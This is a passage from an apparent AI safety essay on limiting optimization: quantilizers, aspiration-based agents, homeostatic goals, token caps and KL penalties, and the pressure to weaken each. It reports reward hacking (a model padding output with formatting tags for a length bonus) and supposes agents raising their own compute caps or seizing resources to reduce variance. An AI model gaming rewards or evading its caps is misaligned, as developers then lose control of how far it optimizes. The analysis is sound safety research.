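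$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}\gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $q=0.01$, for example, a company could generate 10,000 plans of the kind its staff would write, rank them, and pick one of the best 100 at random.

The safety guarantee takes two steps to derive.

1. The quantilizer either drops an action or multiplies its probability by $1/q$, so $Q(a)\le\gamma(a)/q$ for every action.

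2. Let $c(a)\ge0$ be the harm that action $a$ does. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a\gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution, or 100 times for $q=0.01$, as MIRI reports. If the staff's plans do $50 of harm on average, the quantilizer's do at most $5,000 on average. If one staff plan in a million would be catastrophic, the quantilizer picks a catastrophic one at most once in 10,000 times, whereas a maximizer would pick it every time if it ranked first. These limits hold even if nobody knows beforehand which plans are harmful. The quantilizer would also hand the work to an unrestrained maximizer at most 100 times as often as the staff would.

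The guarantee also limits what a quantilizer can achieve. Suppose only one staff plan in a billion would cure a disease. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ would pick it at most once in ten million tries. Lowering $q$ to one in a billion would let the quantilizer find the cure, but would also allow up to a billion times the expected harm of a randomly chosen staff plan.

Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If an agent makes three decisions and quantilizes each one with $q=0.01$, a particular three-action sequence can become a million ($100^3$) times as likely. This matters when the harm comes from the combination, as with three small transfers that together empty an account. Ranking whole sequences restores the factor of 100, but the agent then has to generate and compare complete plans.

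The trusted distribution may also be less safe than it looks. Suppose half of the staff's plans do $1 million of unmeasured harm and the other half do $1 million of unmeasured good. Their average unmeasured effect is zero, yet the top 1% by measured utility could all be harmful. The bound still holds, but it only limits expected harm to 100 times the staff's gross harm, which is too high to offer any protection. The post *when to use quantilization* argues that fully autonomous tasks may have this problem, since ordinary actions can have enormous effects in either direction, and that plain imitation would then be the only strategy with a guarantee.

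*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared quantilizers with maximizers and imitators on three simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its explicit reward measured only how far it leaned. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% of about 3,800 human attempts did much better than the maximizer and clearly better than an imitator that copied all of them. On the other two tasks, which involved a car stuck between two hills and a pinball game, quantilizers beat the maximizer but did somewhat worse than the imitator.

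Carey's theory helps explain why imitation is hard to beat. If the staff's plans lose up to 1 unit on average to unmeasured harm, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ could lose up to 100. Its measured utility must therefore be more than 99 units higher than the imitator's for its guaranteed result to be better.

### Aiming at a target

A quantilizer still prefers more utility to less. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe an agent that doesn't. Its user specifies a set $\mathcal{E}$ of acceptable results, called an aspiration, and the agent must choose its actions so that

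$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]\in\mathcal{E}$$

where $\tau$ lists the totals of whatever the user measures. In their example, the agent has to buy ten apples or oranges in any mixture, for at most one euro each. A satisficer with a minimum of ten could buy a truckload, but for this agent an expected total of eleven would be as much a failure as nine.

The agent uses a model of its surroundings to estimate which totals it could still reach after each action. It gives each candidate action a target, then chooses an action at random, with probabilities that make the average of those targets equal its overall target. If it wants ten apples, and one shop sells bags of 6 while another sells crates of 12, it buys a crate with probability 2/3 and a bag with probability 1/3, for an average of ten. In a longer task, it updates the target after seeing the result of each action. Dima and colleagues prove that this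 method works whenever the target is achievable and the model is correct.

Many plans usually lead to the same target, so a designer could give the agent a second test that favors plans that change little else. An ordinary satisficer lacks this preference for mild plans. The agent also has no reason to keep recounting the 32 paperclips, because once its expected total is right, becoming surer of the total brings it no closer to its goal.

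However, the agent that bought apples never comes home with exactly ten, and a target for the average can permit much worse gambles. An agent told to heat a house to an average of 20°C could meet the target by tossing a coin to choose between 0°C and 40°C. The second test determines whether it does so, but nobody has a test that reliably rules out every extreme plan. The proof also requires a finite model in which the agent never returns to an earlier situation. Today's language models don't use a planner like this to choose their words, so a developer could not simply enable this method in them.

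### Too much as bad as too little

Roland Pihlakas's approach would rule out the coin toss. Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, proposes that AI systems should pursue several goals at once, with targets for needs such as food and water, and diminishing returns for open-ended goals such as money. One way to write the needs is as a squared deviation from each target:

$$U=-\sum_i w_i\,(h_i-h_i^*)^2$$

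As in Keramati and Gutkin's model of animals, $h_i$ is the level of need $i$ and $h_i^*$ is its target. The weight $w_i$ sets how much need $i$ counts. With a weight of 1, a steady 20°C scores 0 and the coin toss averages −400.

The table shows how three ways of adding up goals score the same ten units. The squared deviation is measured from a target of 5 for each good, and the last column is the sum of $\ln(1+x)$ over the goods.

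| Units of A | Units of B | Plain sum | Squared deviation | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 3.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | −18 | 3.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −50 | 2.40 |

Both curved functions reward balance, but only the squared deviation has a level that counts as enough.

A penalty that grows with distance also limits how much an agent will neglect one goal for another. Suppose each gold coin is worth 10 and takes the agent's water one unit further from its target. The fifth coin adds a penalty of 9, so the agent takes it. The sixth would add 11, so the agent stops. Pihlakas suggests treating safety goals the same way, as constraints that tolerate small violations but increasingly penalize larger ones. But if collecting coins didn't affect any need on the list, the list wouldn't limit how many the agent collected.

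Squared deviation has another weakness, which the aspiration-based agent avoids. Its expected value is the squared bias plus the variance, like the errors that Hägele and colleagues measured, so an agent minimizing it can improve its score by reducing the variance even when the average is exactly on target. This gives the agent a reason to insulate the house, then guard the boiler, then guard the power station. The target alone would not stop this, but a cost that the agent cares about soon would, as with the recounting.

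Writing a good objective is also not enough if the trained model doesn't follow it, and BioBlue's models stopped keeping to their targets even though the targets were in their prompts. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that training never satisfies an objective perfectly, because data are finite, networks can't represent every function, and training stops before it finds the best solution. This is a problem for attempts to instill homeostasis by changing the reward. The paper adds that nobody can tell in advance where further optimization of an imperfect goal will begin to do harm, so general-purpose AI needs a firm limit on how far developers optimize it. The case for having a limit is stronger than the case for any particular one, because developers who don't know where harm begins can't be sure that a given limit will prevent it.

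### A cap from outside

Developers already impose one kind of limit without knowing where the danger lies. *ReLaX* (2025) states a common form of the training problem for reasoning models, in which the model maximizes its expected reward subject to

$$|o|\le L_{\max}$$

where $|o|$ is the length of its output in tokens. The model gains nothing by finishing under this fixed budget, unlike an agent that pays a price for each token.

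To compare a token penalty with a token cap, suppose success is worth 100 points and every thousand tokens halves the chance of failure. One agent loses 1 point for every thousand tokens it uses. The other has no penalty but can use at most 20,000 tokens.

| Situation | Tokens used by the paying agent | Tokens used by the capped agent |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokens cost a tenth as much | 9,000 | 20,000 |
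| Success is worth 100 times as much | 13,000 | 20,000 |
| Success is worth a million times as much | 26,000 | 20,000 |

An agent whose objective includes a penalty for each token it uses will waste less computation on ordinary tasks, but the penalty restrains it less as the stakes rise. A fixed cap on tokens applies whatever the agent's goals are, so it suits a developer who doesn't know them. The cap must be low enough to prevent harm, however, and a drastic plan may need few tokens. Since the agent may have reason to raise its cap, the developer has to enforce it in software that the agent can't change, and count the tokens used by any copies the agent starts.

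### What restraint gives up

Each design sacrifices some performance, and a company that removed the restraint could hope to gain what its competitors gave up.

| Design | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | High-scoring answers that the reference model would rarely write |
| Quantilizer | Plans much better than the trusted source's best |
| Aspiration-based agent | Anything beyond the target |
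| Homeostatic goals | Extra output once every need is met |
| Fixed budget | Tasks that need more time or computation |

Only the KL penalty has faced much competition so far, and some developers have dropped it. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training reasoning models, leaves it out because such models move far from their starting point anyway. DAPO also uses a program to check whether the final answer is right, which is harder to fool than a reward model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that other recent work calls the penalty too conservative for long reasoning, although the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 includes it.

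Other developers keep the penalty because it improves performance. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without it, and a weight of 0.0001 fixed the problem. A penalty that small stabilizes training but does little to restrain the trained model. Under the exponential choice rule, a reward advantage of only about 0.0014 would make a one-in-a-million output the more likely choice. Rewards that a program can check can also contain errors. The same model learned to collect a bonus for length by adding extra formatting tags with no useful reasoning in them.

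A company could weaken a quantilizer just as gradually. Cutting $q$ from 0.01 to 0.001 would give it better plans at once. If one trusted plan in a million is catastrophic, the cut would also raise the highest possible chance of catastrophe per plan from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A company that carried out 100 plans a year would still have at least a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe that year, and might conclude that the change was safe. The users of an aspiration-based agent could likewise raise its target after every success, as Wells Fargo's managers did with their sales goals.

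Restraint will last longer where customers want it. Pihlakas argues that an agent that fails to balance its goals is unprofitable as well as unsafe. This is plausible for a warehouse, where overstocking one product wastes money, but not for a company that wants the largest market share it can get. Customers also have a reason to cap computation, since they pay for it, but they would raise the caps as computing became cheaper.
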